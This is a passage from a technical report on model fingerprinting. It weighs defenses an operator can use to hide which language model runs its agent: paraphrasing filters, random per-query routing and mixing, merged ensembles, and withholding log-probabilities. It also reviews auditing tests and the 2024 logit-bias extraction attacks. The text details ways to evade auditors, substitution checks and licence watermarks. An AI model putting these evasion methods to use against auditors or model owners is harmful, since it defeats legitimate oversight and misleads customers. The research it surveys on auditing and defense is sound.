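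If the counterparty doesn't retrain its classifier, the kind of rewrite also determines whether it will notice that something is wrong. Armstrong let one classifier return several possible sources, or none, when it was uncertain. It nearly always did so on paraphrases, and named a single wrong model in only 0.3% of cases. On imitated filings it named a single wrong model in 40.8% of cases, and in 85.7% for the worst model. An operator that wants the counterparty to rehearse confidently against the wrong model should therefore prefer a change of style to a plain paraphrase. A rewriter can also be trained to make classifiers name a particular wrong model. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a rewriter led classifiers trained on unmodified text to name the chosen model 60.8% of the time.

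Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase, translate or summarise the answers of five chat models, and trained a separate classifier on each version to identify which model had written the answer. Accuracy was about 97% on the original answers, 91.4% on paraphrases, 91.8% on translations into Chinese and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Results for four smaller open models were almost the same, with 92.2% on paraphrases and 57.5% on summaries.

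Modarres and colleagues found a larger loss. Among their eight models, accuracy fell from 81.4% on raw answers to 77.9% when the rewriter changed only about a third of the sentences, and to 71.9% on full paraphrases. The 55.9% mentioned earlier was for full paraphrases that the team also trimmed and stripped of formatting. The team recomputed all the features for each version of the text, which implies that they trained the classifier on the same kind of text they tested it on.

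| | Raw answers | Rewritten, classifier trained on raw text | Rewritten, classifier trained on rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurian and colleagues, best instruction | 98.9% | 24.4% | not tested |
| Armstrong, paraphrase | 98.7% | 51.0% | 99.8% |
| Sun and colleagues, paraphrase | about 97% | not tested | 91.4% |
| Modarres and colleagues, paraphrase | 81.4% | not tested | 71.9% |

The results are compatible if we account for how each classifier was trained. Rewriting defeats a classifier trained on raw text but only weakens one trained on rewritten text. Armstrong's row is the most direct evidence because it covers both kinds of training on the same passages. However, its raw figure comes from a classifier that uses words, while the other two figures come from one that uses short strings of characters.

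The last column still ranges from 71.9% to 99.8%, and the amount of training data may explain much of this. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 answers per model and found that accuracy kept rising until about that number. Armstrong's collection held 16,384 passages per model, all on one subject and written to similar prompts. Modarres and colleagues had about 640 training answers per model, on very mixed subjects, and used a simple statistical classifier, whereas Sun's team fine-tuned a language model. The simple classifier was already much weaker on raw text. A counterparty with its own copies of the candidate models can generate as many training answers as it will pay for, so the higher figures probably better indicate what a determined counterparty could achieve.

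None of these experiments tests a retrained classifier against a rewriter drawn at random, as in the Oak Ridge filter. Sun's and Modarres's teams each used a single rewriter, whose style was the same in every answer and so could not cause classification errors. With eight rewriters, a classifier would have to learn what each hidden model's answers look like after each one rewrites them, which should take more data. It is an open question whether this would also lower the highest accuracy the counterparty can reach.

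### Which signals survive

A paraphraser replaces the most recognisable habits first. In Sun and colleagues' data, ChatGPT often began with "certainly" and Claude with "based on the text", and the first token of an answer was enough to identify the model about half the time. A classifier was still right 73.1% of the time when the researchers replaced every word with a dummy string and kept only formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. The models are from 2024, and newer ones will have other habits.

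Other signals are harder to remove. Stripping the punctuation from an answer and shuffling its words left accuracy at 88.9%. So a classifier needs very little grammar or sentence structure, and can identify the model mostly from which words occur and how often. Shuffling the letters as well lowered accuracy to 39.1%.

Modarres and colleagues trained separate classifiers on different kinds of evidence, which shows what each treatment removes:

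| Evidence used | Raw answers | Full paraphrase | Paraphrase, then stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation, repetition | 52.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Vocabulary statistics and grammar | 60.7% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Words and short character strings | 80.1% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Embedding of the whole answer | 66.0% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All combined | 81.4% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Length and layout survived the paraphrase almost intact because the prompt required the rewriter to keep the original arrangement of paragraphs and lists and stay within about 15% of the original length. An operator can remove these signals with ordinary software, without a second model. In the same study, cutting up to 15 words from each end of the raw answer and removing the formatting lowered accuracy to 71.9%, the same as the full paraphrase. Cutting words blindly would spoil a customer's answer, but an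 operator could safely remove stock openings and closing offers of further help.

Individual words were the strongest evidence throughout, and they are difficult to hide because many of them convey the content. A rewriter can turn "certainly" into "of course", but if one model recommends a chair for its lumbar support and another for its warranty, the rewriter has to keep "lumbar" and "warranty", or close synonyms, to avoid changing the advice. It must also keep the number of options, the examples and the caveats. Sun and colleagues asked a language model to describe such differences, and it described ChatGPT's answers as detailed and rich in background, and Claude's as concise and limited to the essentials.

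This puts a limit on what a faithful rewriter can achieve. Let $X$ be the original answer, $Y$ the rewritten one, and $C$ a function that extracts the content of a text, such as its claims, figures and recommendations. If the rewriter preserves content, then

$$C(Y) = C(X).$$

A counterparty that sees only $Y$ can therefore compute $C(X)$, so it can identify the model at least as accurately as the content alone would allow. The filter can reduce accuracy below that level only by changing what the answer tells the customer. Summaries do this by leaving out details and examples, which fits the much lower accuracy on them. They might suit a service whose customers want short answers anyway.

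The experiments don't establish where the limit is. Modarres and colleagues instructed their rewriter to preserve every fact, number and qualification, but they accepted any paraphrase that wasn't empty, so some of the drop to 71.9% could come from lost or altered content. Some of the remaining accuracy surely comes from wording that a more thorough rewriter could have changed.

Shorter text also makes the model harder to identify. Using paraphrased and stripped answers of at least 400 words, Modarres and colleagues identified the model with about 50% accuracy from the full answers. Accuracy was about 22% with a 50-word extract from the beginning or middle, and about 27% with one from the end.

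A counterparty can make up for short answers by collecting more of them, which happens naturally in a negotiation (covered in a later section). Suppose a classifier is right 55.9% of the time on each answer and spreads its errors evenly over the other seven models. If its errors on different answers are independent, the model it names most often across five answers is correct about 83% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because a classifier that confuses two models on one answer is likely to confuse them on the next. Still, the filter protects less as the conversation gets longer.

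Rewriting could be more effective against AdaptPrint, which compares exact wording and has the candidates continue the service's answer. A paraphrased answer is no longer the hidden model's own text. The counterparty could also paraphrase the candidates' answers before comparing them, but the candidates would still be continuing the paraphrase instead of the original text. It is unknown how much accuracy AdaptPrint would lose.

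The filter is therefore worth considering mainly against counterparties that use ready-made tools, if the operator can accept the delay and price of a second model call. If a counterparty trains its own classifier, the filter will make that classifier somewhat less accurate, and the counterparty will need more answers or more training data.

### Marks planted by the model's maker

The fingerprints described so far are side effects of training. Some developers also plant one deliberately, so they can prove that a service is running their model in breach of its licence. A rewriting filter may not remove a planted fingerprint.

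Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, trained three open models of up to 8 billion parameters to leave a statistical mark in their answers to French prompts. At each position in the text, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The training makes the model choose green ones slightly more often than it otherwise would. To a reader the text looks normal, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and a text of $n$ tokens contains a share $\hat{\gamma}$, the test statistic is

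$$Z = \frac{\hat{\gamma}-\gamma}{\beta\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/n}},$$

where $\beta$ is a correction for uneven variance. For unmarked text, $Z$ rarely exceeds 2 or 3.

Because $Z$ grows with the square root of $n$, the owner can compensate for a weak watermark by collecting more text. If $\gamma = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$, and paraphrasing leaves only a one-percentage-point excess of green tokens, a 200-token answer gives $Z \approx 0.3$, which is indistinguishable from chance, but a thousand such answers together give $Z \approx 9$.

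The team used a thousand queries in its tests. In one test, GPT-5 mini paraphrased all the answers, and in another it translated them into Chinese and back. The detector found the mark in all five repetitions of both tests on all three models. It also succeeded against a paraphraser built to remove marks of this kind, even though the paraphraser considerably weakened the signal in each answer. An older method, which trains a model to give set answers to as many as 1,024 particular questions, failed after paraphrasing on two of the three models.

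This matters less for the buyer of chairs, who doesn't have the key. But an operator that uses a marked model without permission can't rely on a paraphraser to hide the model from its owner. The operator would have to block the marked subject entirely, if it could find out which subject that was, or stop the owner from collecting a thousand answers.

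## Spreading queries over several models

Blocking and rewriting both try to disguise a single model, but an operator can also spread queries over several. The LLMmap team's defense did this for a few flagged answers, but an operator can do it for all of its traffic. This takes little engineering, because gateways offer many vendors' models through one interface. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites Vercel's AI Gateway, OpenRouter and LiteLLM as examples. The amount of protection depends mostly on how the operator chooses which model answers.

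### Routing by difficulty, by conversation and by query

An operator that routes by difficulty or price sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. This saves money but hides little, because similar messages go to the same model. The buyer of office chairs can send several messages that resemble offers and will probably get every reply from one model, which is then as easy to fingerprint as if it were the only one. The buyer can ignore the other models, since only the one that handles offers is worth rehearsing against.

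With random routing per conversation, the operator picks a model at random when a conversation starts and keeps it until the end. Fingerprinting still works within the conversation because it needs only a handful of messages. The buyer can't rely on last week's identification, but can practise on each of the operator's models in advance, identify the current one in the first few messages, and send the opening that works best on it. If starting again carries no penalty, the buyer can also abandon conversations until they get the model that offers the best terms. The operator can prevent this by always giving a buyer the same model, but then the buyer has unlimited time to identify it.

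Random routing per query draws a model separately for each message, which breaks Li and colleagues' assumption that one model answers throughout the probing. AdaptPrint adds up scores from three opening questions, and if the operator draws from three equally likely models, all three answers come from the same model only one time in nine. The follow-up questions also work less well, because one model may be asked about text that another wrote. LLMmap pools eight answers, and even with only two equally likely models, all eight come from the same one less than 1% of the time.

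Each answer still carries the fingerprint of the model that wrote it. AdaptPrint's continuation step works on one answer at a time, so routing doesn't affect it. Sun and colleagues' classifier also needed only one reply. Per-query routing makes it harder to combine evidence from several answers, but it doesn't hide which model wrote each one. Its main benefit is that knowing which model wrote the last answer doesn't help predict which will write the next.

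In a merged ensemble, several models contribute to each answer, for example by voting on drafts. Merging works differently from routing and is easier to judge once the effects of routing are clear.

### A student project's test of random routing

In *Can't Find Me*, a course project at Northeastern University, Luke Currier tested sending each query to a randomly chosen model as a defense against *Hide and Seek*, an attack by Iourovitski and colleagues (2024). The attack uses two language models. The Auditor writes prompts for the hidden model and a set of known ones, building on the results of earlier rounds. The Detective is told that one of the known models belongs to the same family as the hidden one. After each round, it names two models that seem to behave alike and gives its reasons. The original attack identified models with up to 72% accuracy.

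Currier rebuilt the attack with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as Detective and five known models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Most runs lasted 10 or 15 rounds. The prompts were often odd, such as a request for the story of how a universe with seven physical laws was born, using self-reference exactly three times.

The project compared three defenses. Prompt compression used a tool called LLMLingua to shorten each prompt before it reached the model, which might remove the wording a probe depends on. Output perturbation replaced random words with synonyms and shuffled the sentences. The third defense picked a model at random for each answer from a group of two to five.

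With random routing, the Detective could not identify the hidden model with any accuracy, because the evidence from one round contradicted the evidence from the previous round. Compression and perturbation did little to stop the attack, and perturbation sometimes made the answers much worse.

This is weak support for routing. The rebuilt attack was right only about 44% of the time without any defense, and Currier doesn't report what guessing would have scored. The experiment was small, and its text gives no success rate for the attack against random routing. The Detective also wrongly assumed that it was looking for one model with one relative among the known models, when up to five models were answering. A counterparty that knew about the routing would instead try to work out which models wrote which answers.

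Currier suggests that the counterparty could group similar answers into clusters, then run the attack on each cluster separately. If the counterparty has a list of candidate models, it can skip the clustering and classify each answer on its own. Suppose there are ten candidates, and the operator draws equally from three of them. The classifier is right on 80% of answers and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine candidates. Over 200 answers, it will assign about 56 to each of the three models in use and about 4 to each of the other seven. Real errors are less evenly spread, since classifiers confuse closely related models, but a counterparty that can collect a few hundred answers will soon learn which models are in use.

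### How mixing dilutes the evidence

The case is harder for the counterparty when one model answers only occasionally. Let a share $r$ of the answers come from model B and the rest from model A. For any set of answers $S$, the mixed service gives an answer in $S$ with probability $(1-r)A(S)+rB(S)$. This differs from $A(S)$ by $r\,(B(S)-A(S))$, so the total variation distance, which is the largest such gap, is

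$$d_{TV}\big((1-r)A+rB,\;A\big)=r\,d_{TV}(A,B).$$

With $r=0.1$, the distance between the mixed service and pure A is a tenth of the distance between B and A. In 200 queries, about 20 answers come from B, and the number usually falls between 12 and 28.

The number of queries needed to notice those 20 answers depends on the method. If a test compares averages, the signal is proportional to $r$ and the noise falls with the square root of the number of answers, so halving $r$ quadruples the number of queries needed.

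It is more efficient to look for individual answers that A would almost never give. If B gives such an answer with probability $q$, the chance of seeing none in $m$ queries is $(1-rq)^m$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, it is enough to send about

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{rq}$$

queries. With $q=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, this means 60 queries at $r=0.1$ and 120 at $r=0.05$, so halving $r$ only doubles the work.

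In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) derive both rates and check the more favourable one. Their method, IRIS, asks a service for random numbers or strings, since each model's random choices are biased in a characteristic way. They mixed answers from pairs of models drawn from a set of 17. IRIS needed a median of about 64 queries to rank a mixed service as more suspicious than a pure one 95% of the time when B's share was 5%, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%.

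The favourable rate applies only if B gives some answers that A practically never does. When A and B are almost the same model, B gives few such answers, and the number of queries again grows as $1/r^2$.

### Tests of whether a service is purely one model

Most experiments on services that mix models are meant to check whether a vendor that charges for one model secretly sends some requests to a cheaper one, not to identify an unknown model. The vendor names the model it claims to use, so the auditor can compare the service with a trusted copy of that model.

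Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* how easily mixing can defeat such a check. They used MET, which compares the two sets of answers as wholes. The genuine models were two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and the substitutes were compressed copies that store each weight in 8 bits. The prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in several languages, and the answers were at most 50 tokens long. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy, MET detected the substitution only about 5% of the time. It also raises a false alarm 5% of the time on a genuine service, so it could no longer distinguish the two.

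But that was an unusually hard case, because a compressed copy behaves almost exactly like the original. Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers to separate originals from compressed copies, and the classifiers did no better than chance. In the formula above, $d_{TV}(A,B)$ was already small before the mixing made it smaller. An operator that wants to frustrate a rehearsing buyer would mix models that behave differently, and such mixtures are much easier to detect.

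*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a check designed to be harder to evade. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the service and many from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks them by how predictable their words are under the trusted copy. If the service is genuine, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If a share $r$ of answers comes from another model, only that share of the ranks departs from the even spread, so mixing models dilutes the signal in this test too. The researchers note that an operator can also vary the share from prompt to prompt, or according to what a customer asked before.

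A newer test does much better by looking for outliers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the named model on their own hardware and measure how surprising it finds each answer. For the token at position $t$, let $s_t$ be the surprisal (the negative log-probability the model gives to that token), $H_t$ the surprisal the model would expect on average at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. The score of a whole answer is

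$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

An answer from the named model should usually score near zero, and a score above 3 should be rare. But an honest vendor's settings, such as a higher temperature to make answers more varied, can shift all the scores at once. API-TAIL therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, then counts the answers that score above 3. It flags the service if the count exceeds what the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

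The thresholds were between 5 and 8 outliers in 200 answers. If the other model supplies 10% of the answers, about 20 come from it, and fewer than half of those need to be outliers to reach the threshold. The team tested this with Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it as the named models, building the mixtures from real answers by several substitutes. Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and answer length, with a median of 0.99. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With answers of at most 30 tokens, both MET and the ranking test had zero power against the main substitutes under the same calibration.

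The results for Qwen3.8-27B show how much the choice of second model matters:

| Model that wrote 10% of 200 answers | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Qwen release, outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Previous Qwen release, developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Sibling with a mixture-of-experts design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Smaller sibling | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |

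All three results below 0.69 involve the previous release of the same model. More queries usually raise the test's power. With 400 queries instead of 200, power against the outside host's version rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on short answers and from 0.69 to 0.93 on long ones. But the version on the developer's own platform was still rarely detected in long answers, with power of at most 0.07 even when it wrote a quarter of them. An operator can thus hide a second model, most reliably by choosing one that hardly differs from the first.

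### Working out which models are in the mixture

A counterparty has a harder task than these auditors because it hasn't been told which model to expect, and it wants to know which models are in use and how often each one answers. If API-TAIL flags a service, the auditor learns only that at least some of its answers come from something other than the named model in a legitimate configuration.

Some methods go further. IRIS runs a classifier on every answer, which gives a probability for each candidate model, and then averages those probabilities. Let $g_k$ be the average the classifier gives on answers known to come from model $k$, and $w_k$ the unknown share of that model in the service. The average over the service's answers should then be close to

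$$\bar v=\sum_k w_k\,g_k,$$

and a computer can search for the shares that fit best. This works if no model's average can be reproduced by blending the others. When Zhang and colleagues added two or three models to a known one and sent 200 queries, the largest error in any share was typically 3 to 4 percentage points.

Miao and colleagues ask for simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, and record how often each option comes up. They then look for the second model, and the share of queries it answers, that make the observed counts most likely. In simulations with 16 models, where the second model was not specified in advance and answered half the queries, the estimated share was typically off by about 6 percentage points after 250 queries and 3 points after 1,000.

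Both methods were given the main model's identity, and every model in the mixtures was on the list of candidates. In principle, a counterparty can do without the main model's identity by treating every model's share as unknown. The equations stay the same, but there are more ways to fit the data, so the counterparty would need more answers. Closely related models are the main obstacle. In a test with 80 queries, where the second model wrote 30% of the answers, IRIS had an average power of 0.85 on 218 of the 272 ordered pairs of models. The researchers had excluded the other 54 pairs in advance as too hard to separate, and many of these paired related models, such as two sizes of Qwen3.

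An operator can also resist requests for random numbers as it resists other conspicuous probes. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple filter that recognised all 13 plain requests for randomness and three of four disguised ones. A chair seller's operator could refuse such requests or send them all to one decoy model.

Hidden system prompts also make detection harder. Miao and colleagues tested four instructions that change only how a model answers, such as to use lowercase or a particular data format. With any one of them, their test rejected a genuine DeepSeek model in at least 99% of audits. One honest service adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. Every agent that sells or negotiates has a system prompt, so a counterparty using these methods could easily mistake a single model with a system prompt for a mixture of models.

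Tests based on factual questions hold up better. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects obscure numerical facts on which a model gives the same answer every time, even if it is wrong, and other models often give a different one. Across six configurations with various role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, the test detected all 60 complete substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials on genuine services. A rewriting filter wouldn't help the operator evade it either, since a faithful paraphrase has to keep the wrong number.

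This makes the test less sensitive to mixing. In replays of stored answers from eight pairs of models, the second model had to handle 15–34% of requests before detection reached 95% if it was a budget model, and 22–55% if it was in the same class as the first. To estimate the second model's share, the researchers divide the observed rise in mismatches by the rise they would expect if that model answered everything. If they don't know which model it is, they get a range. For example, if mismatches rise by 12 percentage points, the share is 30% for a candidate that would raise them by 40 points if it answered everything, and 20% for one that would raise them by 60.

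### Why mixing can help when the models are known

A determined counterparty may well learn which models an operator uses, but it still doesn't know which one will read its next message. To see how much that uncertainty matters, suppose the counterparty is a buyer who can tailor an offer to one model. The tailored offer earns the buyer 10 if that model reads it and 2 if any other does, while a generic offer earns 5 whichever model reads it.

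If the seller uses one known model, the buyer sends the tailored offer and earns 10. If the operator draws from $k$ equally likely models for each message, an offer tailored to one of them earns on average

$$\frac{10+2(k-1)}{k}=2+\frac{8}{k}.$$

With two models, the tailored offer earns 6 on average, which is still better than the 5 from the generic offer. With three models it earns about 4.7, and with four only 4, so the buyer does better to send the generic offer. The buyer's rehearsals then no longer help it, even though it knows the full list of models.

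The models don't have to be equally likely. If the most common one has share $p$, an offer tailored to it earns $2+8p$ on average, which beats the generic offer whenever $p$ exceeds 37.5%. Mixing in 10% of other models would defeat many auditors, but a buyer who prepares for the main model still earns 9.2 on average, compared with 10 if there were no mixing. To protect itself from rehearsal, the operator needs a fairly even mixture of models that behave differently. Such a mixture is easy to detect, but detecting it doesn't help the buyer in this example.

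The operator has to draw the model separately for each query. If it draws once per conversation, the buyer can identify the model first and then choose its offer. By the same calculation, a buyer that identifies the model correctly with probability $a$ earns $2+8a$ on average. At 90% accuracy that is again 9.2, however many models the operator uses.

The example also assumes that no offer works well against all the models. If the buyer finds one that earns 7 against each model, it will earn 7 whichever model the operator draws. The buyer can search for such an offer by rehearsing against every model on the list and keeping the offer with the best average. The operator should therefore choose models by how differently they behave in the task, which may not be clear from their names. For example, two of the Granite models in Mammadli and colleagues' experiment played Chicken in opposite ways.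 An even mixture of the two would hold firm in about 48% of rounds, and no single reply would work well against both.

Repeated attempts weaken the protection further. In the example, a badly aimed offer earns the buyer 2 instead of 5. If there is no such penalty for failure, the buyer can keep sending the tailored offer until it reaches the model it was written for. With four equally likely models, the chance of reaching that model at least once is 58% in three attempts and 76% in five. An operator can limit this in a negotiation by making one model's refusal binding on all the others.

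Random routing may even make things worse against attacks such as the LLMmap team's planted web page, because the attacker needs only one success and can leave the page in place for as many visits as it takes. An attack that might never work on a single robust model will work on a pool of four whenever the most vulnerable one reads the page. Random routing suits situations where each attempt is costly or final, such as a sealed bid or a last offer.

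### Merging several models into one answer

Currier wanted to test voting, in which every model drafts an answer and the group picks the best, but lacked the computing power. The likely effects of merging follow fairly directly from how it works, but they need testing.

Voting leaves the winning model's fingerprint in the text. It also makes the choice less random than a draw. If one model usually writes the best reply to an offer, it will win most of those votes, and the buyer can prepare for that model alone. Voting is therefore more like routing by difficulty than random routing, even though every model works on every message.

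The operator can instead have one model write the final answer from the others' drafts. That model acts much like a rewriting filter, and its own habits will show in the answer, as the rewriter's sometimes did in the Oak Ridge test. The drafts would still influence the advice, so rehearsing against a copy of the final model alone would be imperfect practice.

An operator can merge models more deeply by averaging their probabilities before choosing each token. In an even blend of A and B, the averaged probabilities at each step are at a distance of $\tfrac12 d_{TV}(A,B)$ from each model's. Every answer then comes from both models, so classifying answers one by one no longer reveals which models were blended. The operator needs all the models' probabilities and a common set of tokens, so in practice it probably has to host related open models itself.

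A blend of this kind is in effect a new model and behaves as consistently as an existing one, so a counterparty can record its fingerprint and recognise it next time. But the counterparty has no copy of the blend, and to build one it has to guess which models were merged and with what weights. A pool of 42 candidates allows 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three, even before counting unequal weights. If the counterparty guesses correctly and can obtain the models, it can rehearse against an exact copy, and the tailored offer earns 10 again. Merging therefore protects only while the models and weights stay secret, whereas random routing can keep working after the counterparty has learned everything except which model will be drawn next.

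### What honest auditors lose

Customers, researchers and model makers also have reasons to find out which model is behind a service. Fang and colleagues audited 28 model offerings on six reseller platforms and found seven whose answers were inconsistent with the advertised model. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the cheaper version failed the test on five and the more expensive version on one. These failures don't prove substitution, but they are evidence a customer would want. An outsider can't distinguish a reseller that secretly sends a third of its requests to a cheaper model from an operator that picks models at random to frustrate rehearsals.

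Spreading queries also dilutes any statistical mark that a maker has planted in its model. In the earlier example, a thousand paraphrased answers gave a test statistic of about 9. If the marked model writes only a quarter of them, the statistic falls to about 2.2, which is too low to prove that the mark is present. The maker would need sixteen times as many answers to get back to 9.

Cai and colleagues suggest that auditors could look beyond the text by using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify what software and model they are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced tokens generated per second by less than 3%. The operator has to install the hardware and agree to be checked. It could in principle give the certificate to an auditor and withhold it from counterparties.

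An operator that wants to make rehearsal unprofitable could also take the simpler step of publishing its models and their shares. It would lose nothing by doing so in the payoff example, because the buyer already knows both. An auditor could then test whether the service matches the published mixture. Miao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a gateway announces that it will send requests to a particular fallback model when it is overloaded. The auditor then knows the fallback model in advance and only has to estimate its share.

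## Withholding log-probabilities

The defenses described so far change an answer's text or the model that writes it. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities with the text, which make it much easier for the counterparty to identify the model.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often has around 100,000 entries. The softmax function turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities,

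$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the software draws the next token from them. The log-probability of a token is $\ln p_i$. Interfaces that return log-probabilities usually cover the chosen token and up to 20 of the likeliest alternatives.

Suppose a buyer asks the chair seller's agent for a discount, and the agent's model would open its reply with "Yes" 30% of the time and "Unfortunately" 70% of the time. The text of a single reply shows the buyer only which word the model drew. If that reply includes log-probabilities, the buyer also sees −1.20 for "Yes" and −0.36 for "Unfortunately", whichever word was drawn. The buyer can then look for a candidate model that gives the same two numbers. The numbers will match closely only if the buyer also reproduces the conversation, including the hidden system prompt, because every earlier token affects them.

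*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a method for checking whether a suspect model derives from a known one. The method works with or without log-probabilities. Each probe tests which of two tokens the suspect model is more likely to produce. The tester can compare the two tokens' probabilities directly if they are available, and otherwise has to send the same probe many times and count the first words of the replies.

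*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much money log-probabilities save in a closely related task, detecting when a vendor has changed a model. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and compares the average log-probability of each listed token with its average in an earlier period. It needs averages because the values vary slightly between identical requests, partly due to other requests the hardware is processing at the same time. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with this method, $146 with MET, which compares texts, and $332 with a test based on multiple-choice algebra questions. The log-probability method was also the most sensitive of the three and could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

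### A signature in the output layer

Complete lists of scores reveal something that no system prompt can hide. Just before it computes the scores, a model condenses the text so far into a vector $h$ of perhaps 4,096 numbers, called the hidden state. Its output layer is a fixed matrix $W$ with one row per token, and the scores are

$$z=Wh.$$

So 4,096 numbers determine all 100,000 scores, and most conceivable lists of scores can never occur.

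A toy model with three tokens and a single hidden number shows the effect. If $W$ is the column $(2,-1,1)$, every list of scores is a multiple of it, such as $(4,-2,2)$. A second model with the column $(1,1,-3)$ can never produce that list, so it identifies the first model. In a real model, the possible lists form a 4,096-dimensional flat space inside the 100,000-dimensional space of all lists. Once a counterparty has collected 4,096 independent lists, it can write any further list from the same model as a weighted sum of them, but almost never a list from another model. Log-probabilities work as well as scores because the two differ only by the same constant for every token.

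The system prompt changes $h$ but not $W$. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, therefore suggest using this test to catch a service that runs an open model behind a hidden prompt in breach of the model's licence. They tried it on training checkpoints of the small open model Pythia-70m. An output from one checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's space but not the spaces of the checkpoints before and after it. The test is so sensitive that lightly fine-tuning the output layer is enough to evade it.

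### The attacks of 2024

No vendor returned complete lists of scores, but two teams found a way to assemble them. OpenAI's interface returned the top five log-probabilities and also offered a logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to a token's score. Customers use it to ban or encourage particular words. If a user adds a large bias $B$ to four tokens, they join the usual top token $R$ in the top five. With $y$ for the returned log-probabilities, each of the four scores follows from

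$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B.$$

Each query yields four scores, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 queries.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They counted the independent directions in the lists and found that the hidden state had 1,024 numbers in the model ada and 2,048 in babbage, which nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed. For under $20, they also recovered the output matrices of both models, up to a linear transformation that outsiders can't determine. They found the exact hidden size of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo too, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it. They estimated that recovering the full matrix would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

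Finlayson's team independently collected nearly 6,000 complete lists of log-probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo, for less than $1,000. The lists contained between 4,600 and 4,650 linearly independent directions. The team guessed that the model's true embedding size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected vendors before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to the paper, the changes resemble the defenses it proposes, which include refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities and replacing logit bias with a plain list of banned tokens. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped returning log-probabilities for the tokens in the user's prompt.

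If an operator withholds log-probabilities but keeps logit bias, a user can still recover the model's token scores. The user can raise a token's bias until that token becomes the answer, and the bias required shows how far its score was below the top one. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the interface returned five log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on these extra queries for protection. They pointed out that fewer queries are needed once somebody has mapped a model's space and shared the result, because about 4,096 scores are then enough to fill in the rest of any new list.

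### Signatures that are hard to forge

An operator could also return false log-probabilities to make it look as if another model is answering. This is easy if the counterparty checks only the flat space, because the operator can adjust each list until it fits the other model's space.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe a further constraint. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden state to a standard length just before the output layer, so these states lie on a sphere. The output layer stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid whose shape is specific to the model. They adjusted outputs from four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, to fit one another's flat spaces. The true source was still the closest match by several orders of magnitude, even when compared with the previous saved version of the same model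 from training.

To forge this signature without the model's weights, an operator would have to work out the ellipsoid from the model's outputs. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for the small model babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. Computing the ellipsoid for the 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, according to the team's extrapolation.

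But an operator that only wants to hide its model doesn't need to forge a signature, because altering the outputs erases the real one, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge. A short list of scores doesn't contain the signature at all, since 20 scores determined by 4,096 hidden numbers can take almost any values. The geometric signatures can therefore expose an operator's model only if its interface gives out thousands of values per reply, either directly or through logit bias.

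### Which vendors still return them

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to 710 working endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter, and 164 of them (23%) returned log-probabilities. Fireworks AI and Azure gave five values per token, xAI gave eight and the other vendors gave 20. The models that returned log-probabilities included all of xAI's, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open models. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to offer log-probabilities. Their claim overlooks xAI and Google, but it implies that Anthropic did not offer them.

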